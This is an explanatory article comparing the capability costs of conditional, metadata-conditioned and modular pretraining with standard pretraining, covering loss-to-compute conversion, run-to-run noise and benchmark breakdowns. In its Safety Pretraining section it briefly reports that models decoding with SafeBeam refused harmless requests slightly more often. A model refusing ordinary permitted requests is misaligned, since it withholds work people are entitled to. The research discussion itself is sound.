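# Capability costs of conditional and modular pretraining compared with standard training

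## What counts as a capability cost in pretraining?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. In pretraining, the first stage of building one, the network learns most of its knowledge of language and the world from an enormous body of text. Standard pretraining treats every document alike. Conditional pretraining attaches labels to the text, and modular pretraining directs chosen text into parts of the network that a developer can later switch off. Because both methods serve a purpose besides prediction, they may produce a weaker model than standard pretraining would with the same data or the same computing power. The capability cost is the size of that shortfall, and it can be negative, since some labels appear to speed up training.

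### Standard pretraining

Standard pretraining trains a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in unlabelled text. The model reads a sequence of tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of Germany is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Berlin". Training then adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers inside it, often billions of them) to make the token that actually came next more likely. In standard pretraining, all parameters are updated on all data. Because the text already contains the correct next token, nobody has to label anything, and training can run on very large datasets. The physics paper *Large Language Models* (2025) gives 10^11 to 10^14 tokens as typical.

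The quantity that training pushes down is the cross-entropy loss, the average surprise per token. For a text of N tokens:

loss = −(1/N) · Σ log p(token i | all tokens before it)

A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one half would have a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. Many studies instead report perplexity, the exponential of the loss. Lower is better for both. A loss of 3.00 corresponds to a perplexity of about 20, as if the model were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

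Loss measures how well a model predicts text, but most users care about abilities such as answering questions or writing working code. Benchmarks test these abilities with fixed sets of problems that have known answers. Loss and benchmark accuracy usually improve together, but the findings of some of the studies below depend on cases where they don't.

### Conditional training and modular pretraining

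In conditional training, a developer puts a control token before a text to mark one of its properties, and the model learns to predict the text given that token. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) scored each sentence or line of code automatically, then placed a "good" token before those above a threshold and a "bad" token before the rest. The model trained on both kinds of text, and the researchers used the "good" token as a prompt when generating text. The technique is called metadata conditioning when the label is information about the document, such as its web address, topic or quality score. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) labelled a Wikipedia article by putting the line "URL: en.wikipedia.org" and a blank line above its text. Their method, MeCo, ends with a cooldown,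 a final period of pretraining on unlabelled text, so that the model also works without labels.

Modular pretraining assigns chosen data to designated parts of the network. It usually does this with gradient routing, which masks parameter updates according to the data's label, so that what the model learns from virology papers, for example, is stored mainly in a virology module. Deleting or switching off that module after training is called ablation. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, show the effect of ablation on a small model trained on children's stories, with a separate module for stories about aliens. They gave it an opening in which Samuel wakes before dawn to a strange whirring noise. With the module on, Samuel goes outside and meets a small glowing alien. When the module is switched off, the model still writes fluent sentences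 but leaves out the aliens, and Samuel looks out of the window and sees tiny robots working in the fields.

Developers want these methods because they let them adjust a model's behaviour and knowledge after training, which is otherwise hard. One training run can then serve users who should get different behaviour or knowledge, such as a vetted virology laboratory and the general public.

Work on modular pretraining distinguishes three kinds of data. Core data is general text, retain data is specialised text that teaches capabilities the developer wants to keep, and forget data is specialised text that teaches capabilities the developer wants to remove. The usual baseline for removal is data filtering, which excludes the forget data from training. Modular pretraining is related to the better-known mixture of experts, a network with many parallel sub-networks (experts) that uses only a few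 of them for each token. In the common form, a learned router picks the experts, and nothing guarantees that each subject ends up in its own expert.

### Four ways to measure the cost

The simplest measure is average benchmark accuracy after training on the same number of tokens. Gao and colleagues trained models of 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens and averaged their scores on ten benchmarks. The standard model scored 55.7%, and the one trained with web addresses scored 56.7%.

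A one-point gain looks larger when restated as tokens saved. Gao and colleagues had to train a standard model on 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7% without labels, so the labels saved a third of the data. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), a model trained with fine-grained labels needed 60 billion tokens to match a standard model trained on 100 billion.

Modular studies tend to start from loss and convert it into a compute ratio, which is the fraction of the baseline run's compute that the baseline needs to reach the tested model's loss. A ratio of 1 means no capability cost.

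Perplexity and benchmark scores can lead to different conclusions about the same models. In the web-address experiment, the labelled model had a perplexity of 13.3 on held-out text, against 13.2 for the standard model and 12.9 for the standard model trained on 240 billion tokens. By perplexity, the labels did not speed up training and may have made the model slightly worse. Gao and colleagues rely on the benchmarks, citing earlier work in which perplexity did not track performance on tasks. That choice is reasonable, but it means that a "speedup" in a labelling study and a "compute ratio" in a modular study are not directly comparable.

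The remaining measure applies to methods that pursue two goals at once, such as capable and inoffensive text. Researchers plot each method's scores on both goals and identify the Pareto frontier, the set of methods that no other tested method beats on one measure without losing on another. Korbak and colleagues plotted the rate of undesirable text against the distance between a model's output probabilities and those of GPT-3, a much larger model. They treated a smaller distance as a sign of greater general capability. Conditional training was the only one of their feedback-based methods on the frontier in all three of their tasks.

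Whether a method is on the Pareto frontier depends on which other methods it is compared with, and adding a better one would remove it. Being on the frontier also doesn't limit the capability cost. A model that produced only blank pages would be useless, but it would generate no offensive text, so it would be on the frontier unless another method also got to zero. Korbak and colleagues describe conditional training in their abstract as Pareto-optimal "among those we explored", and they compared it with other ways of using feedback. Their conditionally trained model still did worse than standard pretraining on HumanEval, a benchmark of programming problems.

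Modular methods have more than two goals. Roland and colleagues list performance on core, retain and forget data, resistance to attempts to restore the forgotten capability, training cost, serving cost, memory and complexity. They conclude that no method is best on all of them. With that many criteria, nearly every serious method will be on some Pareto frontier.

### From a loss gap to a compute cost

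The compute ratio, in the form that Roland and colleagues use, is

CR = L⁻¹(loss of the model) / L⁻¹(loss of the baseline)

Here L is the baseline's fitted learning curve, which gives its loss after any amount of training. The inverse, L⁻¹, gives the amount of training the baseline needs to reach a given loss.

An example with invented numbers shows what the conversion does. Suppose the baseline's learning curve is

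L(C) = 1.8 + 1.2 · C^(−0.15)

where C is compute and the full baseline run is C = 1. The baseline then finishes at a loss of 3.00. A modified model, given the same compute, finishes at 3.02. Setting L(C) = 3.02 gives C^(−0.15) = 1.22/1.2, or about 1.0167, and so C ≈ 0.90. The baseline had already reached 3.02 with a tenth of its run still to go. A gap of two thirds of one percent in the loss is a tenth of the compute.

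The table extends the invented example to other losses, and adds a second curve that is flatter because its exponent is −0.05.

| Final loss of the modified model | Perplexity | Compute ratio, exponent −0.15 | Compute ratio, exponent −0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.98 | 19.7 | 1.12 | 1.40 |
| 3.00 (same as baseline) | 20.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3.02 | 20.5 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 3.05 | 21.1 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| 3.10 | 22.2 | 0.59 | 0.20 |

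A small loss gap can take a lot of extra compute to close, and the flatter the loss curve, the more it takes. Ten percent of a pretraining run is a significant expense for a developer. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) puts pretraining at over 95% of the training cost of DeepSeek V3, a large Chinese model.

Flat curves explain the tokens-saved figures too. The standard model in the web-address experiment gained 4.4 points of average accuracy between 16 and 48 billion tokens, but only one point between 160 and 240 billion. Late in training, a point takes so many tokens to gain that any method that adds one will appear to save a lot of data.

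Roland and colleagues measure the baseline's loss about 100 times during training, separately for each kind of data, and fit a curve to it. They use the inverse of this curve to convert both the tested model's final loss and the baseline's own final loss into compute, so that errors in the fit largely cancel in the ratio of the two. The aim is a high ratio on core and retain data and a low one on forget data. The invented curve has a floor at 1.8, a loss that no amount of compute can reach. Their fitted curve has no floor, so any loss converts into some amount of compute, including losses better than the baseline's. Leaving out the floor makes little difference close to the baseline, where a curve without a floor but with the same slope at C = 1 also gives 0.90 for a loss of 3.02.

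The method probably makes the tested models look slightly better than they are. Developers usually lower the learning rate (the size of each parameter update) towards the end of a run, which reduces loss, but the baseline's loss in the middle of its run does not include that reduction. A shorter baseline run that lowered its learning rate towards its own end would have reached a loss of 3.02 with less compute than the curve indicates, so the true ratio would be below 0.90.

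### What a fair comparison holds equal

Every yardstick above compares a modified run with a standard one, and the answer is only as good as the match between them.

Tokens are the easiest thing to match, but models trained on the same number of tokens may still see different amounts of text. When Korbak and colleagues tested data filtering, they discarded low-scoring documents and repeated the rest several times to fill the same token budget, so the filtered model saw less distinct text. Labels also take up tokens. If a study counts them in the budget, the labelled model gets slightly less real text, and if it leaves them out, the model gets slightly more compute. The difference is negligible for a short web address on a long document, but less so for a token on every sentence.

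Floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training, are the better measure of compute when the networks differ in shape. The number of operations is roughly proportional to tokens multiplied by active parameters, which are the parameters used to process a given token. If a module adds 10% to the active parameters, a run with the module always on has to stop after about 91% of the tokens to use the same compute as a run without it. Roland and colleagues shorten their modular runs by a factor calculated this way.

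Total parameters are a separate consideration because modules that are switched off still occupy memory. Four modules that each add 10% to a layer make it 40% larger, even if only one is ever on at a time. Matching active parameters with one module on also makes the modular network smaller than the baseline when every module is off. In the children's-story experiment, the baseline's layers were 2,048 units wide, while the modular network had a permanent core of 1,856 units and modules of 192. With every module off, its layers were 192 units narrower than the baseline's, so some of any loss on core data could come from size alone.

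Uneven tuning is the hardest flaw to notice in these comparisons. The best evidence comes from a neighbouring field, research on optimizers, which are the rules that turn prediction errors into parameter updates. Papers in that field had claimed training speeds 1.4 to 2 times those of the usual optimizer, AdamW. When Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW and ten rivals with equal care, the largest speedup was about 1.4 times for models with 0.1 billion parameters and about 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion. Much of the claimed gain had come from poorly tuned baselines. In one widely copied baseline recipe, correcting the learning rate alone made training up to twice as fast. They also found that the ranking of two optimizers can flip late in a run, as the learning rate falls, which is a reason to compare only finished models.

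Saving a third of the tokens is a speedup of 1.5 times, and a badly tuned baseline alone can make a method look faster by well over that. The studies of labels and modules chose their training settings in different ways. Korbak and colleagues tuned learning rate and batch size (the amount of text behind each update) separately for each method and task. Roland and colleagues tuned both on standard models and used the same values for everything, which if anything favours the baseline. Gao and colleagues trained the labelled and unlabelled models with the same settings, taken from earlier work. Identical settings are a sensible default, though the best settings for unlabelled text may not be the best for labelled text.

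Prompt format also has to match, since it can change a score by more than the training method does. The web-address model scored 63.8% on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, when the prompt included five solved examples, and 54.7% when it included none. The test suite that Gao and colleagues used for their main results poses each question both as multiple choice and as a text to complete, and keeps the better score. This guards against a model losing points only because of the question's format.

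### Why one run is weak evidence for one point

Two copies of the same model will score differently if they are trained from different random starting values or on the same documents in a different order. Pretraining is expensive, so many studies train each model only once and cannot measure this variation.

The size of the noise depends heavily on the benchmark. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) followed a one-billion-parameter model through the last 30 saved checkpoints of a single run. Its accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged over 1.7 points, so a one-point difference on a single benchmark like this is almost worthless as evidence. They also trained ten copies with different starting values and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between checkpoints also tended to vary more between copies, so a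 study with only one run can still roughly estimate its noise. Measures based on probabilities, such as perplexity, were more reliable than accuracy, which is a reason to use the compute ratio.

Averages over many benchmarks vary less between runs than scores on a single benchmark. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of the same standard setup, each with three billion parameters, averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. The paper tested a warm-up on artificial symbol sequences, which added 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points when the researchers compared runs that shared a random seed (the number that fixes the random choices). On BLiMP, a grammar test, the warm-up's effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a single comparison could have shown either a loss or a gain. *PolyPythias* (2025), which covers ten runs at each of five model sizes, describes pretraining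 as largely stable, with some exceptions.

Variation between training runs also differs from the error bar that most readers know, which reflects the limited number of test questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) separates the two for a model in fine-tuning, a later and shorter stage of training. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, the choice of questions added an uncertainty of ±3.4 points, and variation between training runs was about twice as large. Results from fine-tuning one model and scoring it on one test may well be noisier than pretraining results averaged over ten tests, but adding questions would not have removed the variation between runs.

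Gao and colleagues ran each of their experiments once. To estimate the noise, they finished the last 10% of their standard model's training three times on different data, and the averages had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. Because the three copies shared the first 90% of training, this check leaves out variation from the starting values and early data. The three full runs of the three-billion-parameter model suggest a standard deviation nearer 0.25, or about 0.35 for the difference between two single runs. A one-point average gain is therefore probably real, while a gain of 0.3 could easily be noise. Even this is generous to the gains, because three runs give a very imprecise estimate of the standard deviation, and the true figure could be several times larger.

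Converting a score difference into training tokens magnifies the noise as well as the effect. In the web-address experiment, increasing training from 160 to 240 billion tokens raised the score by one point. At that rate, half a point of random variation would equal 40 billion tokens, a quarter of the original run.

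## Does marking text as good or bad lower a model's capability?

The claim that conditional training is Pareto-optimal comes from Korbak and colleagues, who wanted a model to learn from offensive, private or untidy text without imitating it. They found almost no loss of capability on English benchmarks and a noticeable loss on programming problems. Their models were very small by today's standards. Later projects applied the idea to models more than ten times as large, but published very little on how much the labels themselves reduce capability.

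### How the good and bad tokens worked

All the models used the GPT-2 small design, which has 124 million parameters, and trained on 3.32 billion tokens, about the best amount for that size. The three tasks were avoiding offensive language, avoiding personal information such as phone numbers and email addresses, and writing Python code that follows PEP8, the language's style guide. Korbak and colleagues drew 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a public text collection, for the first two tasks and 1.5 million Python files from GitHub for the third.

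Automatic scorers, called reward functions, determined whether each segment (a sentence of English or a line of code) got a good or a bad token. The toxicity scorer estimated the probability that a sentence was offensive. Of the other two, one counted pieces of personal information per character and the other counted breaches of the code style guide per character. For both, a single detected violation was enough for a bad token. The toxicity threshold was so strict that only about 5% of sentences passed, so many of the sentences marked bad were harmless.

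When the researchers generated English text from a good token, they blocked both control tokens from the rest of the output. Labelling each sentence or line worked much better than giving each document one label. Leaving about 1% of segments unlabelled also helped slightly, probably because it made text without control tokens more familiar to the model.

The experiment compared conditional training with standard pretraining and with four other ways of using the same scores:

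- Data filtering drops the documents with the lowest average scores.
- Unlikelihood training treats good segments as usual but lowers the probability of each token in a bad one.
- Reward-weighted regression makes high-scoring segments count for more in the loss, with a weight that grows exponentially with the score.
- Advantage-weighted regression bases this weight on how far the score exceeds the model's own prediction of it.

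### Little or no cost on English benchmarks

The labels reduced the average toxicity of the models' output by a factor of about 13. Korbak and colleagues sampled 4,096 texts from each model, and the average toxicity score was 0.0141 after standard pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training. The classifier that scored these texts had also labelled the training data, so the true improvement may be smaller if the model learned to write insults that the classifier misses.

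One capability test was LAMBADA, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. The conditionally trained models were slightly more accurate on it than the standard ones, for both the toxicity and the personal-information tasks. Most of the other methods lost accuracy, especially for the toxicity task.

The other English test was GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Each model is first fine-tuned on the task, so GLUE mainly measures how useful the knowledge from pretraining is as a starting point. The table gives averages over eight tasks.

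| Pretraining method | GLUE average, toxicity models | GLUE average, personal-information models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Data filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 | 70.1 |

Conditional training lost 0.7 points in one case and gained 0.4 in the other, both within the standard deviation over three fine-tuning restarts. These differences are also small compared with the benefit of pretraining, since a network with random parameters averages only 53.4 after the same fine-tuning. The restarts don't capture variation between pretraining runs, so the true uncertainty is larger. If anything, the comparison favours standard pretraining, because the researchers chose the fine-tuning settings on a standard model and reused them for the others.

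The table also shows that using feedback in pretraining can substantially lower a model's capability. The toxicity model lost 14 points when trained with reward-weighted regression, and its toxicity barely fell.

Conditional training gave models a less varied mix of words across samples than standard pretraining did, although individual samples were about as repetitive. Korbak and colleagues did not see any of the methods reduce the models' writing to a few stock phrases.

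### A yardstick that favours standard pretraining

The distance from GPT-3, which Korbak and colleagues used as their measure of general capability, is formally the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. They estimated it from N = 4,096 texts written by GPT-3:

distance ≈ (1/N) · Σ log [ p_GPT-3(text i) / p_model(text i) ]

GPT-3's probabilities are the same in every comparison, so only the tested model's probabilities affect the ranking. The distance is therefore the tested model's loss on text generated by GPT-3, minus a constant. For code, the researchers replaced GPT-3 with a 12-billion-parameter version of Codex, a programming model.

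This measure is biased because GPT-3 came from standard pretraining and sometimes writes offensive text. A model that has learned to avoid such text gives it a low probability, which the measure counts as a loss of capability. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge the bias.

An invented example shows how it works. Suppose that 10% of GPT-3's texts are rude and that a standard model predicts exactly this share. A second model knows just as much, but after a good token it expects rudeness only 1% of the time. Each rude text is then ten times less likely under the second model, which adds log 10, or 2.30, to the loss. Each polite text is 1.1 times more likely, which subtracts 0.095. On average the second model does worse by

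0.1 · 2.30 − 0.9 · 0.095 ≈ 0.14

per text, although it has lost no knowledge at all.

Conditional training reached the frontier despite this handicap. On toxicity it had the best score and the smallest distance of all the feedback methods. On personal information it had the best score but not the smallest distance, and on Python style only filtering produced fewer violations. The frontier result is therefore fairly convincing as a comparison of these five methods. The distances are much weaker evidence about the size of any capability cost, because they can't be split into lost knowledge and better behaviour.

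### The gap on programming problems

The clearest sign of a cost is on HumanEval, where models write short programs and automatic tests check whether they work. Korbak and colleagues gave each model 10 or 100 attempts per problem and counted it as solved if at least one attempt passed. Only filtering matched standard pretraining, and only with 100 attempts. Conditional training did no better than filtering or the two regression methods, and it did worse than some of them.

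The paper's abstract states that conditional training "maintains the downstream task performance of standard LM pretraining". That fairly describes the results on LAMBADA and GLUE but not on HumanEval. The conclusion is worded more carefully. It states that conditional training "tends to match" standard pretraining and lists filtering's better HumanEval result as an exception.

Some of the gap may come from how the researchers ran the test. In training, nearly every line of code began with a control token. On HumanEval, the researchers gave the model a single good token at the start and blocked both control tokens after that, so it had to write programs in a format it had almost never seen. When they measured coding style, they instead let the model put a good token before each new line and removed the tokens afterwards. Running HumanEval the same way would show how much of the gap comes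 from the test format.

Less varied output could also contribute, since a hundred similar attempts solve fewer problems than a hundred different ones, but the diversity measurements covered only the English models. The labels may also have been unsuited to this test, because they marked tidy code, which can still be wrong.

To limit how much of pretraining these losses affect, a developer could train normally at first and add the labels later. Korbak and colleagues tried this by adding the labels, as control tokens, after 50% or 90% of standard training. This was less effective than labelling throughout. The personal-information score (lower is better) was 0.0013 with labels from the start, 0.0018 with labels in the second half and 0.0023 with labels in the last tenth. Adding the new tokens also made the models worse in both capability and behaviour for about the next 100 million tokens of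 training.

### Why tagging might cost less than filtering

The argument for tagging bad text instead of removing it is that bad text also contains useful content. A rude forum post about car repair has grammar, facts about engines and perhaps a good diagnosis. Filtering out such posts to keep a model from writing insults discards all of this, whereas a model trained on tagged posts can learn it and still write politely after a "good" token.

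This only works if the model can still use what it learned from text marked bad when it starts from a good token. The toxicity experiment suggests that it can. Only about one sentence in twenty carried a good token, so a model that drew only on those sentences would have had very little to learn from. Yet when Korbak and colleagues started the model from a good token and measured its distance from GPT-3, it was closer than any other model trained with feedback.

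The direct comparison of tagging and filtering is harder to interpret. Filtering led to the largest distances on the personal-information and Python tasks, but the bias described above could explain part of that. On GLUE it trailed conditional training by only 0.4 and 1.1 points, and on HumanEval it was at least as good. The filter also kept only about the best quarter of the documents, so the filtered models trained on each one about four times, while the tagged models trained on every document once. A developer with enough spare data could avoid this repetition by replacing the discarded documents with new ones.

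The two methods also differed in scale, since the tags applied to sentences while the filter removed whole documents, including many harmless sentences. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered medical text out of training data and found that removing individual tokens reduced medical ability as much as removing documents did, with less damage to other abilities. A sentence-level filter would have been a fairer comparison for sentence-level tags, and might have closed some of the gap.

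Better evidence that discarding text lowers capability comes from work on quality filters, which developers use to pick out well-written or informative pages. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested whether such filters are necessary when compute is plentiful. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, an archive of raw web pages, and applied five standard filters, which kept between 2% and 50% of the tokens. They trained models of different sizes on each version, repeating the data many times, and compared the lowest losses on three collections of cleaner text.

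The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, seemed unlikely ever to do better when trained on the raw text than on four of the five filtered versions. Models with 330 million parameters or more did better on the raw text once they had trained for long enough. Mohri and colleagues then deliberately made the data worse by adding documents with their words in random order. Even these documents eventually helped the 330-million-parameter model, except at the largest amount, where the model had not caught up when the experiment stopped.

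Their explanation is that a large network can process good and bad text in components that do not interfere with each other, while a small network has to use the same components for both. They prove a version of this for a simple linear model that learns several tasks with clearly separable inputs. The model reaches the lowest possible error on every task if its rank (a measure of its capacity) is at least the number of independent tasks. If its rank is lower, the tasks compete for capacity.

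Mohri and colleagues did not test tags, but one of their results suggests how a tag could help. The shuffled documents lowered the average loss over a whole document but not the loss on its first token. At that point the model has no information about whether the words that follow will be in order. A control token would provide this information and might let a smaller model keep the two kinds of text apart.

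This effect probably matters little for present-day training. Mohri and colleagues project that, for the full archive of 240 trillion tokens, models trained on raw text would overtake those trained on one popular filtered version at around 10^30 floating-point operations, about 2,000 times the figure they cite for the largest current pretraining runs. They still expect filters to matter when compute is scarce. Korbak and colleagues' models were also much too small, and trained too briefly, for this effect to explain their results.

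However, the crossover might come earlier for a toxicity filter. A quality filter helps by selecting text that resembles the text in the tests. Removing toxic documents doesn't have this advantage, so there is less gain to offset the lost data.

Tagging also can't replace filtering when the aim is to keep a model from learning something, because a model trained on tagged text still learns what the bad text contains. Anyone who can prompt it with the token for bad text may be able to retrieve that content. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that filtering out text related to biological threats produced models that lacked the knowledge and resisted attempts to restore it. Filtering has worked less well in studies of toxicity and of compliance with harmful requests. The paper tentatively suggests that this is because a model needs precise knowledge to help with a bioweapon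 but not to produce toxic text. On this view, tags are best used to control a model's behavior, with filtering used to limit its knowledge.

### Control tokens in larger models

Google used control tokens for toxicity in PaLM 2, its 2023 large language model. According to Korbak and colleagues, Google tagged only a fraction of the pretraining data and still got good results. Tagging so little of the data should limit any loss of capability. But in *Dolma*, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) reviewed what developers disclose about their training data and concluded that Google had not described the method in enough detail. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the experiment with and without the tokens.

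*Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models* (Rallio, 2023), from the open-source group LAION, presents models with 3, 7 and 20 billion parameters that respond to descriptive tags. Despite the title, these were existing models given up to about four billion tokens of extra training on tagged text. Rallio gave sample outputs, including a helpful and an unhelpful chatbot from the same model, but no benchmark scores.

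The most detailed work at a larger scale is *Safety Pretraining*, by Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025). They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and tagged only unsafe text, inserting the tag at a random 5% of positions within a passage rather than in front of it. The model learns to predict the tag like any other token. When it generates text, a search procedure called SafeBeam compares several possible continuations at each step, discards the half in which the tag is most likely to come next, and keeps the most probable of the rest. Users don't have to type the tag.

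Besides adding the tag, Maini and colleagues had another model rewrite unsafe text in an educational style, and they added examples of refusals and lessons about why some requests are harmful. The table shows how the results changed with each addition. The attack figures are the share of harmful requests that succeeded after the finished model was fine-tuned on harmless mathematics data.

| Training data | Average of nine benchmarks | Successful attacks |
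|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | 42.8% | 38.8% |
| Only text rated safe | 42.7% | 43.8% |
| Safe text and rewritten unsafe text | 43.5% | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals and moral lessons | 42.9% | 20.0% |
| The same, with the tag | not reported | 8.4% |

The four benchmark averages lie within 0.8 points of each other, which is close to what chance could produce. Rewriting the data and adding refusals therefore didn't clearly lower the scores. Training only on safe text didn't lower them either, but it made the model easier to attack, perhaps because the training data contained no examples of the kind of request the model was supposed to refuse.

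*Safety Pretraining* gives no benchmark scores for a model with the tag. Its abstract reports that the attack success rate fell from 38.8% to 8.4% without any loss of performance, but the 8.4% was measured on a model with the tag and the benchmark scores were not. Maini and colleagues also compared tags at 3%, 5% and 10% of positions, and tags in pretraining with tags in fine-tuning alone, but for both comparisons they reported only attack success rates.

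In a follow-up study, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens. Each model began with safe text only, and the models differed in when the safety measures started. The average score on seven benchmarks was 37.2% when the measures started immediately, 36.7% when they started after 20% of training, 35.6% when they started after 60%, and 36.1% when they were never used. Sam and colleagues conclude that the measures do not meaningfully reduce capability and that starting early may slightly improve it.

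Most of that apparent benefit comes from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz. The model with an immediate start scored 12.7% and the model trained only on safe text scored 6.0%, which accounts for more than four fifths of the difference between their averages. It is doubtful that this gap arises because unsafe documents contain facts that safe ones lack, since raw web text and safe text gave almost the same TriviaQA scores in the earlier study, 35.2% and 34.6%. Models with an earlier start were also trained on more rewritten text, and Sam and colleagues credit the gain to the quality of this synthetic material.

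Their experiment included one set of models with the tag and another with only the rewritten text and refusals. Comparing the two sets on capability benchmarks would have isolated the tag's effect. They compared the sets on safety and internal representations, but their capability table has only one row for each starting time and does not separate the sets. Neither study measured the tag's effect on capability.

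Marking text as good or bad probably lowers a model's capability only slightly. If 10% of the training data were unsafe (an invented figure), tags at 5% of the positions in that data would take up 0.5% of the token budget. A bigger risk is that learning to predict warnings in the middle of a sentence makes a model slightly worse at ordinary writing. Ruling that out would require comparing the benchmark scores of models trained with and without tags on otherwise identical data.

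Comparing losses would be misleading unless the researchers left the tags out of the calculation. Because the tags fall at random, even a perfect model cannot predict where they will be. In unsafe text this adds an unavoidable

−(0.05 · ln 0.05 + 0.95 · ln 0.95) ≈ 0.20

to the loss at each position. In the learning-curve example above, a gap of 0.02 corresponded to a tenth of the training run, so a difference of 0.20 would look disastrous even if the model had lost no ability.

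SafeBeam may also have drawbacks. Sam and colleagues ran it with ten parallel continuations, which takes more computation than generating one. They found that with SafeBeam, models that had seen the tag from the start refused harmless requests slightly more often, although the answers they did give were more often helpful. The benchmark scores come from a standard test suite with its default settings, so they don't measure how well a model solves problems with SafeBeam.

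*Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that labels marking quality instead of harm raised the average benchmark score of a model with 7.5 billion parameters. That result may not carry over to harmfulness labels, because a label for well-explained mathematics gives a model far more information about how to solve a problem than a warning about offensive text does.

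## Does telling the model where a text came from speed up pretraining?

Source labels were first used to steer what a model writes. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a 1.63-billion-parameter model on text preceded by codes for its origin, such as Wikipedia, a Reddit forum or a web address. The model continued the opening "A knife" with a frightening scene after the code "Horror" and with a customer review after the code "Reviews".

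MeCo, the method of Gao and colleagues, instead aims to use such labels to help a model learn more from the same amount of text and then work without any label.

### How MeCo trains a model

During the first 90% of training, the domain name of its web address stands above each document. The label gives only the domain, so the Wikipedia article on Bill Gates has the same one, en.wikipedia.org, as every other article in the English Wikipedia. The model reads the label, but the loss covers only the document:

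loss = −(1/N) · Σ log p(token i | label, all document tokens before it)

In preliminary experiments, including the label's own tokens in the loss had slightly lowered benchmark scores.

The last 10% of training is a cooldown on text without labels, because a model that has seen only labelled text does much worse when the labels are missing. The cooldown continues the same run, and the learning rate keeps falling on its original schedule.

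Gao and colleagues packed several documents into each training sequence of 8,192 tokens. A model can normally use text from one document when processing the next, even if the two are unrelated. Blocking this raised the standard model's average score from 55.0% to 55.7%, but the labelled model's only from 56.6% to 56.7%. Without the block, the labels would have appeared to add 1.6 points instead of 1.0. Gao and colleagues suggest that the addresses help a model handle unrelated text in the same sequence. If so, labels will look more useful in studies that let models use text across unrelated documents.

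### A one-point gain that depends on two tests

The one-point gain and the 33% saving in data described earlier come from models with 1.6 billion parameters trained on DCLM, a collection of web pages filtered for quality. Each benchmark prompt included five solved examples. The table breaks down the averages by benchmark.

| Benchmark | Standard, 160B tokens | MeCo, 160B tokens | Standard, 240B tokens |
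|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 36.1 | 36.3 | 37.1 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 75.1 | 75.7 | 75.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 42.7 | 44.1 | 43.2 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 64.8 | 63.8 | 64.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 66.7 | 67.3 | 67.7 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science facts) | 46.0 | 51.2 | 49.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 74.3 | 73.4 | 74.7 |
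| Social IQA (social situations) | 54.2 | 52.6 | 54.9 |
| WinoGrande (what a word refers to) | 62.0 | 64.2 | 62.8 |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite misconceptions) | 35.2 | 38.5 | 37.8 |
| Average | 55.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 |

With labels, seven scores rose and three (CommonsenseQA, PIQA and Social IQA) fell. OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA account for 85% of the average gain. On the other eight tests, the labels added only 0.2 points on average, while the extra 80 billion tokens added 0.5. The 33% figure therefore depends heavily on two tests. This doesn't prove that the improvement was luck, because leaving out the two largest gains after seeing the results will shrink almost any average.

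Oddly, the standard model's scores on both tests fell during training. It scored 50.2% on OpenBookQA after 48 billion tokens but only 46.0% at the end, and its TruthfulQA score fell from 39.1% after 16 billion tokens to 35.2%. TruthfulQA asks about things that many people get wrong, so a model can do worse on it as it learns more of what people write. A higher TruthfulQA score therefore doesn't necessarily mean a model is more capable.

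The size of the saving is also uncertain. If the difference between two runs varies by about 0.35 points, as estimated earlier, the true saving could easily be between 25% and 40%. The intermediate results give a slightly lower estimate. Gao and colleagues gave the labelled model a separate cooldown at several points in training, and it scored 55.4% after 112 billion tokens and 56.1% after 128 billion. It therefore passed the standard model's final score of 55.7% with 20% to 30% less data, although its learning rate was still falling.

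Gao and colleagues also tried filtering the data for quality a second time instead of adding labels, which raised the standard model's average to 56.0%. They don't claim that labels generally beat filtering, because the data had already been through the same filter once.

### Other model sizes and text collections

Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison at three other model sizes and on two other text collections, C4 and RefinedWeb. DCLM is a filtered subset of RefinedWeb.

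| Model size | Training text | Standard | MeCo | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | DCLM, 160B tokens | 51.5 | 51.7 | 0.2 |
| 1.6 billion | DCLM, 160B tokens | 55.7 | 56.7 | 1.0 |
| 3 billion | DCLM, 160B tokens | 59.2 | 59.8 | 0.6 |
| 8 billion | DCLM, 80B tokens | 57.8 | 58.4 | 0.6 |
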